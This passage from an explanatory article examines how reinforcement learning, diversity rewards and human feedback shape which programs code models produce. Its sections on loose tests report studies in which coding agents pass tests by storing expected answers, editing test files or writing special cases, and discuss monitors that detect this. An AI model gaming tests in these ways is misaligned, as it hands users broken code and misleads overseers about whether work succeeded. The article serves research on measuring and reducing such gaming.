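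The low figures for reinforcement learning also need some caution. In the Think and Instruct lines, it started from models that had already lost most of their variety. In the RL-Zero line, it raised pass@1 on MBPP only from 23.9% to 24.8%, and a run that changes so little about which programs pass is a poor test of how much such training can narrow the choice. The reinforcement learning for the Think and Instruct models also covered more than code, so their figures reflect the usual mixture of training and not the effect of tests alone.

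The averages for different models also cover different tasks. A task counts only if at least two of the 16 programs passed, and fewer tasks met this condition for the base model than for the later models. If the tasks that count only for the later models allow fewer solutions, that will lower the later models' averages.

A substantial part of the narrowing on MBPP affected correct programs, so it did not come simply from writing fewer failing ones. Karouzos and colleagues applied a general text-embedding measure to all outputs and then to correct ones. They write that 38% of the loss on MBPP was a real narrowing among correct programs, but their published averages suggest a larger share. From the base model to the final Think model, the embedding distance fell by 0.202 over all outputs and by 0.132 over correct ones, which is 65% as much. The same calculation for the final Instruct model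 gives 62%.

The study's HumanEval results are harder to use. The base model's pass rate is 1.6% in one table and 18% in another. The four post-training datasets also covered 15% to 30% of the HumanEval text, measured by shared 13-word sequences, compared with at most 1.3% of the MBPP text.

Switching off a Think model's written reasoning did not restore any variety on the programming tasks, even though it lowered pass@1 by 20 points on MBPP and 32 points on HumanEval. A developer therefore can't recover the lost alternatives by asking the model to answer directly.

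### Does the training only sharpen what was already there?

Feedback training might never teach a model to solve anything new if it mainly makes probable solutions more probable. Yue, Chen and colleagues made this case in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). According to a summary by Karouzos and colleagues, the paper found that models trained on verifiable rewards do worse than their base models when both get many attempts.

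Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its chance of solving a task at least once in a thousand attempts. Suppose a model solves one task 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%. With a thousand attempts, the starting model almost certainly solves both tasks. The trained model can still solve the second task, but has only a 9.5% chance of doing so in a thousand attempts, so average pass@1000 falls from almost 100% to about 55%.

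The results of He and colleagues for proofs with up to 512 attempts follow this pattern, as does the small fall in pass@64 that Zhao and colleagues observed. The rise in pass@100 that Le Bronnec and colleagues found for code does not fit it, but a rise in pass@k does not prove that a model has gained a new ability. The model may only have learned to present its answers in the form the tests expect.

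After a longer run with code rewards, the Olmo RL-Zero model's pass@16 rose from 14.0% to 89.6% on HumanEval but fell from 54.0% to 53.2% on MBPP. If the model had learned to program much better, it should have improved on both benchmarks. It probably learned how to end a function or mark out its code, which might help on only one.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, designed an artificial task in which they could check every step. The model must shorten a string of letters to a single letter using known rules. A rule might replace "ae" with "c". The researchers first trained a model from scratch on sequences of these single steps, then used GRPO with a reward that depended only on the format and the final letter.

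The task limits each answer to 256 tokens. On 40% of the training problems, the usual solution, which applies one rule at a time, is too long. To solve these, the model has to combine steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a". The original training data contained no such combined steps.

The starting model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems with 1,024 attempts at each, and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems reliably within 16 attempts. For most of the early training, it succeeded mainly with single steps. Combined steps began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook single steps by about 12,500. The model also reused the combinations it had found, so it did not need a new lucky guess each time.

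A strict defender of the sharpening view could reply that the combined steps were always possible, but very improbable. No number of failed attempts can rule this out. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 0.3%. *The Invisible Leash* points out that this kind of training can't reinforce an output with a probability of zero, so any new strategy must have had some probability when the model first sampled it. But the full solution may have had a negligible probability under the starting model. Once training has made one combined step common, the model can plausibly sample a longer solution that uses it.

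Both sides can therefore be right about different experiments. Training on problems the starting model often solves can raise the reward just by making the usual solutions more frequent. Abdulsalam and colleagues made the usual solution fail on some problems, so the model could improve only by finding another one. They report a similar result for Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After GRPO, it found valid shortened solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before training.

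For code, a time limit could have the same effect as the token limit. If a test suite includes the Fibonacci number for n = 36 and allows one second, naive recursion will usually fail and get no reward, while a loop will pass. Ordinary small tests reward both equally, so they would not push a model away from recursion if that is its default. This is an inference from the artificial task, and none of these experiments tested it on programs.

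The comparison with imitation is also useful for code. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained another copy of the model to imitate its own successful answers, a method they call rejection fine-tuning. This copy improved faster at first and then levelled off. It also tried many shortcuts, but a large share of them broke the rules, because an answer can contain an invalid step and still end on the right letter, and imitation copies the whole answer. GRPO also learns from failed attempts at the same problem, so it makes steps less likely if they are more common in failures than in successes.

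### Penalising near-duplicates

The most direct way to preserve variety is to reward it. Le Bronnec and colleagues added a bonus for variety, measured with JPlag, to the reward for passing programs. The bonus uses leave-one-out credit, which lowers the reward for a near-copy of another program and raises it for an unusual one. The table compares results for Qwen3-8B with and without the bonus.

| Benchmark | Pass@1 | Pass@100 | JPlag diversity of passing programs |
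|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 79.1% → 90.0% | 90.8% → 99.2% | 0.275 → 0.921 |
| Code-Contest | 17.4% → 20.3% | 45.6% → 47.7% | 0.279 → 0.397 |
| TACO-Cobalt | 29.2% → 30.3% | 58.5% → 68.7% | 0.263 → 0.623 |

A penalty on repetition raised first-attempt success on MBPP by 11 points, which is more surprising than a benefit when a user draws a hundred programs. Varied attempts during training may have found solutions to tasks on which the model otherwise kept repeating the same failed approach. The gain held up when the researchers repeated the training of Qwen3-4B five times. Average pass@1 was 89.8% with the penalty and 72.3% without it, although the results with the penalty varied more from run to run. On contest problems, first-attempt success rose much less, and for Olmo3-7B it did not rise at all.

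The comparison somewhat favours the new method. Le Bronnec and colleagues tuned the penalty's strength separately for the different benchmarks, trying four or five values, but chose the other training settings to suit the plain reward. This advantage can hardly explain a difference of 11 to 17 points on MBPP, but it could account for some of the smaller differences.

The model probably did not learn many new algorithms. When Le Bronnec and colleagues grouped the passing MBPP programs by JPlag similarity, the effective number of groups per task rose from 17 to 81, but few short exercises can be solved by 81 different methods. The embedding-based Vendi score for all programs rose only from 1.24 to 2.71. JPlag ignores matches shorter than five tokens in this setup, so two short programs that do the same thing with their parts rearranged can seem unrelated. For one task, checking whether some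 numbers in a set add up to a given total, the researchers show three groups that use different methods: a growing set of reachable sums, a table of true and false values, and a recursive search. They did not count the algorithm families across tasks.

Their tests of other rewards also suggest that the benefit doesn't depend on recognising algorithms. For Qwen3-4B on MBPP, a penalty on shared words raised pass@1 from 75.1% to 86.5%, compared with 93.2% for the JPlag penalty. A reward based on code embeddings and a reward for more random sampling each had almost no effect. Raising the temperature to 2 after ordinary training improved pass@100 only from 90.0% to 92.4%, compared with 99.3% for the JPlag penalty. Rewarding diversity without correctness made the programs very varied, but most of them stopped working.

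### Teaching a model its own alternatives

Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) propose a method in *Don't Repeat Yourself* that needs no tests. The model first writes five solutions to each task, one after another, using a process similar to Jangra and Muresan's iterative prompting. Each time, the prompt includes the earlier solutions and a request for something different. The researchers then remove the earlier solutions and the request from the prompt, and fine-tune the model to produce each of the five from the task description alone. They do not check whether the solutions are correct. In an ablation, filtering out the incorrect ones made relatively little difference.

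They tested the method, DRY-SFT, on Qwen3-4B-Instruct using HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two benchmarks with extended test suites, and DS-1000, a set of data-science problems. They measured structural diversity as the mean number of edits needed to turn one passing program's syntax tree into another's, scaled from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Pass@1 | Pass@100 | Structural diversity of passing programs |
|---|---|---|---|
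| HumanEval+ | 75.7% → 73.5% | 85.1% → 96.0% | 0.072 → 0.264 |
| MBPP+ | 66.5% → 64.8% | 74.9% → 87.4% | 0.051 → 0.286 |
| DS-1000 | 35.7% → 29.3% | 50.7% → 63.2% | 0.057 → 0.308 |

The new model does better on all three benchmarks when a user samples three or more programs per task. When the user samples only one, it does slightly worse on the first two and clearly worse on DS-1000.

Two controls show that the gain comes from writing the solutions in sequence. Fine-tuning on five solutions that the model wrote independently changed pass@100 by +0.7, +1.8 and −3.4 points on the three benchmarks. Putting a random number at the start of each training prompt, a method from earlier work, did little better. The gains also appeared on new tasks, with pass@100 rising by 7, 13 and 17 points when Fithian and colleagues trained on half of each benchmark and tested on the other half.

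Raising the original model's temperature recovered part of the gain. Its best pass@100 on HumanEval+ was 91.0%, at a temperature of 2.6, where the gap to DRY-SFT was within the margin of error. Its passing programs were still less varied, at 0.175 compared with 0.264 for DRY-SFT.

The results also bear on the sharpening dispute. After DRY-SFT, the model solved 244 of the 600 problems that it had originally failed to solve in 200 attempts each, and failed 37 that it had solved before. All the training examples came from the model itself, and training used no reward for correctness. Many of the problems it first failed must therefore have been within its abilities, so a trained model that solves such a problem has not necessarily learned anything new.

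Other evidence supports showing a model several solutions to the same task. Fithian and colleagues cite Nguyen and colleagues (2026), who found that a model solves more problems over many attempts if its training data contain several ways of reasoning about each problem. Training on one way per problem worked less well, even when the dataset as a whole contained the different ways in equal numbers. This would explain why developers can't restore variety just by collecting many tasks with one model answer each.

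Across nine open models, DRY-SFT helped most when the original model's passing programs were most alike, and this similarity accounted for about 65% of the variation in the gains. Fithian and colleagues tried only one round of the method and did not follow it with training on test results. Such training might remove the added variety, or it might benefit from it, since a rare program can earn a reward only if the model samples it.

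## What happens when an incorrect program passes the tests?

Suppose the tests for the Fibonacci function check only n = 5, 10 and 20, where the right answers are 5, 55 and 6,765. A program could store these three answers in a table and return 0 for every other input. It would pass the tests, although it is wrong for almost every n. Training on test results would give it a reward of 1, the same as a correct loop would get.

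If a wrong program that passes the tests earns the same reward as a correct one, the reward does not favor the correct one. Suppose 30% of a model's programs are correct, 6% are wrong but pass, and 64% fail. At the optimum with a very weak KL penalty, the failures disappear and the 5-to-1 odds between the other two remain, so 83% of the programs are correct and 17% are wrong but pass. The model is far more useful, but the gap between its pass rate and its true success rate has grown from 6 to 17 percentage points.

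If the two probabilities were reversed, the same training would end with 83% wrong programs. This could happen when the usual program is not the one the prompt asks for, as when Codex squared two numbers and then added them instead of adding them first and squaring the sum. Training without a penalty would tend to widen the lead of whichever program started out more likely, whether it was correct or not.

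### How often tests accept a wrong program

MBPP, the set of short Python exercises used in several of the experiments above, has an average of 3.1 tests per task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compares this with MBPP+, for which the EvalPlus project generated an average of 105.4 tests per task in 2023. Three tests can miss many errors, although having more tests doesn't by itself make a suite thorough.

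Larger tasks have the same problem. In SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real Python projects, a model reads an issue, which describes a fault, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The tests come from the project developers' fix, called the reference patch. Developers usually write such tests to stop an old fault from coming back, and they already know the fix, so they have little reason to think about all the ways to get it wrong.

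Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, checked 17,861 training tasks that had passed the usual quality check, which requires the tests to fail on the faulty code and pass on the reference patch. An AI agent wrote plausible but wrong patches and ran them through the scorer that the researchers use for training. On 5,351 tasks (30%), a wrong patch earned the full reward.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had language models try to pass the tests for 49 tasks without solving the issue each task described. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a human-reviewed subset of SWE-bench. The models saw the issue, the tests and the start of the reference patch. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the reference patch on 6 to 12 further inputs and compared the results.

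| Attacker | Tasks that accept a patch that behaves differently from the reference | Tasks where the difference shows on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is safer to rely on, because a patch can differ from the reference on an input the issue doesn't mention and still be a valid fix. The rates also depend heavily on the attacker, so they don't measure the tests alone. All 49 tasks come from only two projects.

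An attack shows which incorrect programs a test suite accepts, but not what a model writes when it is trying to solve the task. To study this, Rajan examined patches that developers had selected because they passed the tests and had used to train a coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. Of 873 such patches, 19.4% gave a different answer from the reference on a case the issue describes. An AI reviewer judged most of these differences harmless or unclear, but judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes. The same analysis put the rate of wrong fixes at 5.4% for a second training set, and a stricter analysis put it at 2.3% for a third.

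Estimates for benchmark results vary far more. Among 1,344 passing patches by leading models on DeepSWE, another repository benchmark, Rajan confirmed 12 as wrong (0.9%). TestJack, a separate audit that Rajan cites, rejects 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. The two audits cover different models and attempts, but most of the gap probably comes from how they confirm an error. In Rajan's own data, 542 of the 1,344 patches (40%) differed from the reference on a stated requirement, but Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if a series of AI reviewers agreed, which excluded almost all of the 542. No human labelled any of these patches, and the true rate is probably somewhere between 1% and 40%.

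Adding tests gives another estimate of how often incorrect programs pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the test suites of SWE-bench Verified and of part of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark in several languages. The share of tasks that models solved fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points on Verified and 16.46 on Pro. Before the change, the best system had solved 78.80% of Verified and 45.89% of Pro, so a much harder benchmark does not necessarily have better tests. These drops would overstate the problem if some of the new tests rejected valid patches.

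### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also require something the task doesn't specify. Suppose the task is to produce an error when the user enters a negative number, and the tests check for the exact wording of the error message in the reference patch. A patch that completes the task with a different message fails the tests and gets no reward.

Liu and colleagues found that 1,233 of the tasks they kept had tests requiring unstated behaviour. According to Rajan, OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found that tests reject correct solutions in at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks. That figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because tasks whose tests reject correct solutions look hard and so are overrepresented in a sample of hard tasks. OpenAI's July audit of SWE-Bench Pro estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken, though that may include faults other than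 rejecting correct solutions.

Unlike loose tests, which give correct and incorrect programs the same reward, over-strict tests give different rewards to two correct programs. If a model starts out equally likely to write either program and only one passes, then with β = 0.5 the optimum makes the passing one 7.4 times as likely as the other. The reward therefore favours programs that resemble the reference, which may not be typical of human code because it is one developer's solution.

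Liu and colleagues corrected the 1,233 tasks by rewriting each issue to state what the tests require. This takes less work than writing new tests and makes the grading fair, but the tests still accept only the reference's behaviour.

### How often models game the tests

The incorrect programs discussed so far could all be honest attempts at the task. Test gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, means passing the tests without attempting the task, for example by storing the expected answers or changing the tests. On a hard task, honest attempts might pass 10% of the time and gaming attempts 90%. A correct program still gets the same reward as a gamed one that passes, but honest attempts get much less reward on average, so the reward favours gaming.

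Gaming is hard to count because someone has to judge whether a program was a real attempt at the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by using tasks that no program that follows the description can pass. It takes problems from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and either changes one expected answer or adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The prompt instructs the model to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any pass counts as gaming.

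GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench problems with a changed answer, it passed only 2.9%. The researchers allowed up to ten submissions with feedback on failed tests. Averaged over all models, this feedback raised gaming on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38% and honest success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

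The instructions matter even more. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, the strictest prompt, which told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, reduced GPT-5's rate of gaming the tests from 92% to 1%. For o3, another OpenAI model, the rate was above 85% with the looser prompts and 33% with the strictest. The loosest prompt told the model both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which is impossible, so some of what was counted as gaming was the model following one half of a contradictory request. On SWE-bench with contradictory tests, allowing the model to hand a faulty task to a human reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

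In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tested commercial coding agents on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and let the agents read and edit the tests. Most of the problems are solvable, but in nine the tests accept only one of several valid answers or break the problem's rules.

| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored test answers, 145 problems with sound tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
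| Stored test answers, 9 problems with faulty tests | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| Partial method that suits the tests, 145 problems with sound tests | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |

The second row represents only four, three and two programs, because there were only nine faulty problems. Even so, the contrast is large. Models game tests far more often when an honest solution can't pass, which helps explain why GPT-5's rate is 76% in one study and under 1% in another. Over-strict tests are therefore harmful in two ways, because they reject correct programs and make gaming the only way to earn a reward.

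The measured rate of reward hacking also depends on how it is defined. A program might solve small inputs correctly and return a fixed guess for large ones. Gabor and colleagues class this as undesirable but not as reward hacking, because it could be a best effort at a problem the model cannot solve. Counting such programs would raise Claude Code's rate on the sound problems from 2% to 23%.

These rates are for models from 2025. In a later set of runs that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend over time across all developers, but Anthropic's reasoning models gamed less with each generation. The researchers note that the benchmark stayed the same while the models improved, so gaming may now occur on harder tasks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

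### Does training on test results cause it?

None of these rates shows where the behaviour came from. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two models built on the same base model, using multi-step tasks with tools where an honest solution was available. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly by imitation after its initial training, took a forbidden shortcut in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight to reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The difference suggests that reinforcement learning contributes to the behaviour, but Thaman calls the comparison observational because all of the models' later training differed, not just the use of reinforcement learning.

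A better experiment measures the same model before and after training. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Countdown-Code*, using an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives the puzzle in one file and the test in another, and can change both. The training reward depends on whether the test passes (and on formatting), while the researchers separately check whether the answer is right.

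Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to game the test. The others got better at the puzzle. The researchers then had the models that had not learned to game the test imitate 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2% of these had passed by gaming. After imitation, the models still almost never gamed the test, but several began to during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up gaming it more than 96% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

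This fits the theory well. Fewer than 200 examples were enough to make gaming appear occasionally, and training then favours it because it always passes, while honest attempts often fail.

The models also gamed tests on HumanEval, where they had received no such training. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share that gamed them rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over both training stages. For Qwen3-8B, the increase came from reinforcement learning on test results, which raised the share from 3% after imitation to 17%. Another language model labelled the programs, and its labels agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels.

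*It's Just a Small Weapon (2026)* uses the same before-and-after design to study reinforcement learning in environments that a model can game, testing the model on impossible versions of coding tasks. It concludes that earlier training meant to give a model particular rules or values does not prevent gaming.

Zhang's experiment covers tests that are incomplete but not open to tampering. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, without a KL penalty. One copy got its reward from the original tests and the other from the extra MBPP+ tests. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds and specified the main analysis in advance.

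On new tasks, the copy trained on the better tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang scored both copies with the extra tests, which should, if anything, have favoured that copy. The loose tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. Some of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests.

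Incorrect programs that passed the tests were about as common in the first steps of training as later, and the model already wrote the same wrong outputs before training. Zhang concludes that the training selected existing errors and did not teach the model to exploit the tests. Two other small models gave broadly similar results.

The damage from training on loose tests seems to depend on whether a single trick works on every task and whether the model ever samples it. Such a trick existed in Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle, but not in Zhang's MBPP experiment, where the wrong programs were varied, honest mistakes. Zhang's result is therefore not evidence that loose tests are harmless, nor is Khalifa and colleagues' result evidence that training on tests generally leads to gaming. Both experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models may find shortcuts that small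 ones never sample.

Scores on larger tasks leave more room for an effect. Liu and colleagues trained models on repository tasks and changed only the training data. Removing faulty tasks and strengthening weak tests each improved results on new tasks, although the stronger tests lowered the model's scores on its training tasks. The overall gain is modest. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified after training on one unfiltered dataset and 65.0% after training on curated tasks from three datasets. On one version of SWE-Bench Pro, it scored 38.3% with either training set.

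### Better tests and what they cost

Language models can cheaply write more tests to catch incorrect programs, but these tests can also reject correct ones. Rajan had a model write tests to block the wrong patches found on SWE-bench Verified. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch, because of errors such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation. Using them as a reward would have made the loose test suites too strict.

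Running every new test on the reference patch removes those that the patch fails, but a test that the reference passes can still miss the error it was meant to catch. Rajan therefore also ran each test on the wrong patch. Of seven tasks that an AI judge had declared repaired, only one met this standard. A later version of the process produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-agent-LM training data.

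Human effort doesn't guarantee that a test suite will reject wrong programs either. The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan later attacked 100 sampled tasks and still found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of them.

Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced gaming to almost zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks because they could no longer use the tests to work out what a task required. Letting models read the tests but not edit them restored the honest success rate, but didn't stop models from writing special cases. Hidden tests are a weak check if they resemble the visible ones. In three cases in the *EvilGenie* experiments, Claude Code wrote a partial solution that passed both the visible and hidden tests.

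Strict filtering can also make a model worse when developers use tests to select examples for supervised fine-tuning. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on equal amounts of code filtered in different ways. Another language model wrote the tests. Requiring a program to pass two tests instead of one raised average pass@1 by 3 points. Requiring three or four made the results worse.

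This seems to happen because stricter filters mostly remove programs for hard problems. In a separate comparison, a training set with more hard problems beat one with more easy problems by 6 points, even though the researchers required programs to pass only 60% of their tests. More thorough tests helped more than additional tests of the same quality. Tests aimed at edge cases added 3 points, and tests designed to separate competing solutions added another point.

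Many of the programs that the filter discarded were probably correct. Human programmers reviewed the model-written tests for 300 programs and judged only 21% to be correct and complete, and another 53.6% to be correct but incomplete. Of the programs that had failed these tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts. Discarding correct programs along with incorrect ones reduces the variety of correct solutions, so a model that learns from the remainder sees fewer unusual ones.

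Gureja and colleagues got better results by accepting programs that passed 60% to 80% of their tests, but only when the tests were thorough. On one benchmark, reducing the threshold to 70% lowered the score by half a point with the weakest suite and raised it by up to a point with better ones. Correctness still mattered, since training on solutions that passed gave results 3 points better than training on solutions that failed when the problems were held fixed.

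The study did not include reinforcement learning, where partial credit works differently. Suppose a program that passes 80% of the tests earns 0.8 instead of 0. With β = 0.5, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a fully passing program over this one by 1.5, compared with 7.4 under an all-or-nothing reward. Partial credit gives the model something to learn from on tasks it can't yet solve, but it also penalizes nearly correct programs less. Even with partial credit, a program whose errors lie outside the tests still earns the full reward.

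The easiest remedy for gaming may be to remove gamed solutions from the imitation data before reinforcement learning starts. When Khalifa and colleagues did this, gaming stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the best result of any remedy they tried. Prompts that forbade gaming also suppressed it, but honest success fell to about 40% with the milder prompt and to zero with the stricter one. Deducting part of the reward for gamed solutions preserved honest success and cut gaming on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Gaming in the puzzle always involves changing a file, so a simple file comparison is enough to detect it and apply the penalty, but wrong programs that don't tamper with the tests are much harder to detect.

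### Can a model recognise its own wrong programs?

If a model could tell its wrong programs from its correct ones, developers could use its judgement where tests are missing or weak. In an early study, *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) mixed wrong programs that pass a weak check, such as a tenth of an extended test suite, with an equal number of correct ones. CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 classified about 60% correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and mostly erred by accepting wrong programs. GPT-4 reached about 80% and did not have this bias.

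When the models had to predict an incorrect program's output without seeing the task, all of them except GPT-4 often gave the output that a correct program would have produced. They seem to have recognised the familiar program that the code resembled and overlooked the difference. If so, a preference for typical code affects how models read programs as well as how they write them.

Using a different model as the judge didn't solve the problem, since models were no worse at detecting their own wrong programs than those of other models. Telling a model only that a program was wrong and asking for a repair usually worked less often than having it start again.

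Newer models are better judges on some tasks. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no confirmed case of gaming or partial methods on problems with sound tests, though there were only 12 confirmed cases in total. In *ImpossibleBench*, AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of gamed solutions to LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where the code is spread over many files. Recognising that a program stores the test answers is also easier than finding an unintentional mistake. Rajan's AI judge assessed whether a new test would catch a particular wrong patch. Of its 61 "yes" answers that could be checked by running the code, 31 were right.

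## How does human feedback change the choice?

A test gives two correct programs the same reward, but a programmer comparing them may prefer the one that is faster, clearer or more familiar. Training on these preferences can therefore directly change how likely the model is to produce each correct program. A programmer can also prefer an incorrect program that looks right, whereas a perfect test would reject it.

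The Bradley–Terry model turns raters' votes between two outputs into rewards. It assumes that each output y has a reward r(y), and that raters prefer A to B with probability

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

If 75% of raters prefer a loop to a recursive program, the odds are 3 to 1, so the loop's reward is higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. In RLHF, developers train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict raters' preferences. They then use its predictions as the reward for new programs that no human has seen. DPO doesn't use a reward model, but in theory it has the same optimum as RLHF.

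With a KL penalty of weight β, a reward difference of d multiplies the odds between two programs by exp(d/β) at the optimum. If 75% of raters prefer one program and β = 0.5, the multiplier is 3², or 9. A loop that started 10 to 1 ahead of recursion would end 90 to 1 ahead if the raters preferred it, and only 1.1 to 1 ahead if they preferred recursion. With β = 0.1, the multiplier would be 59,049, so the model would almost always produce the program that 75% of raters preferred. If the raters were evenly split, the odds would stay at 10 to 1, as they do when the reward comes from tests that both programs pass.

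### A bonus for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters push models towards text that is already common. They cite psychological findings that people like things they have seen before and are more likely to believe text that is easy to process. They call the resulting preference for familiar text typicality bias, and write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + ε.

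Here r_true(y) is how well the output does its task, π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, and α is the strength of the bias. The last term, ε, is the same for every output to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect the odds. Typicality here means a text's probability under a model, which stands in for how familiar the text is to people.

Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum with a KL penalty gives

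π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β).

The bonus becomes an exponent because exp(α log π_ref(y)/β) equals π_ref(y)^(α/β), which raises the total power on π_ref(y) to 1 + α/β. With α = 0.25 and β = 0.5, the power is 1.5, so two equally good programs with starting odds of 10 to 1 have final odds of 10^1.5, or about 32 to 1. With the same bias and a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the power is 3.5 and the odds are about 3,200 to 1.

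The bonus can also keep a familiar mistake more probable than the correct program. Suppose a wrong program starts out ten times as probable as the correct one, and being correct adds 1 to the reward. At β = 0.5, training without the bias would leave the wrong program 1.4 times as probable. With α = 0.25, it would still be 4.3 times as probable, even though the raters recognise the error and mark it down.

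This formula applies to individual texts, and the odds between algorithm families can change differently. Suppose loops have a total probability of 30%, spread evenly over 1,000 texts, while recursion has 3%, all in one text. Raising each text's probability to the power 1.5 makes the two families equally likely, because 1,000 × 0.0003^1.5 equals 0.03^1.5. The odds of loops over recursion would rise from 10 to about 32 only if both families spread their probability over texts in the same way. The bias could therefore increase the share of a rare algorithm that people nearly always write in the same way.

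### How good is the evidence for the bias?

The main test uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness rating. The answer with the higher mean log-probability per token tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 Base did. An answer whose log-probability was one standard deviation above average for these pairs was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating than one that was one standard deviation below average.

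Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A well-organised answer may be both easier for a model to predict and more helpful, so part of the estimated α may reflect real quality.

The estimates also can't go straight into the formula, because they are weights on the mean log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For two programs of 100 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the mean is a weight of 0.0057 on the total. That would change odds of 10 to 1 to only 10.3 to 1 with β = 0.5, but to 37 to 1 with β = 0.01. A bias of the measured size could thus be negligible or important, depending on the strength of the penalty, β.

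A second test compared five base models' probabilities with the recorded preferences in four datasets, using 2,500 pairs from each. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. *Verbalized Sampling* describes this as 4 to 12 points above chance, but the lowest figure is 1.6 points above chance, which is within the margin of error. This test is also weaker than the first because it doesn't match the answers for correctness, and because the preferences in one dataset came from GPT-4.

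None of these datasets is specific to code, so the size of α for programs is unknown. Bias is also harder to define for code. Programmers have good reason to prefer conventional code, since their colleagues have to read and change it. But the same preference would be a bias if it led them to reject an unfamiliar algorithm that was just as clear and much faster.

Collecting more votes would not remove the bias. A reward model that predicts the raters perfectly will also reproduce their taste for conventional answers, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out. Replacing the raters with AI judges may not help either. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that earlier work traced models' apparent preference for their own writing to a preference for text they find easy to predict. The paper itself found that training after the base stage makes a model's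 writing more predictable but barely changes its preferences as a judge. These results are about prose.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

If a trained model nearly always gives its most typical answer, a different prompt may bring back the others. Zhang and colleagues proposed a method called verbalized sampling, in which a user might ask for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of one joke. The most typical reply to that prompt is a list of five different jokes. In principle, the stated probabilities could match those of the reference model, but only if the trained model can report them accurately.

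In creative writing, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did. For poems, about two-thirds of the gain came from just asking for several poems at once. The average diversity score was 11.4% with a direct request, 18.3% with a request for several poems, and 21.9% when the request also asked for their probabilities.

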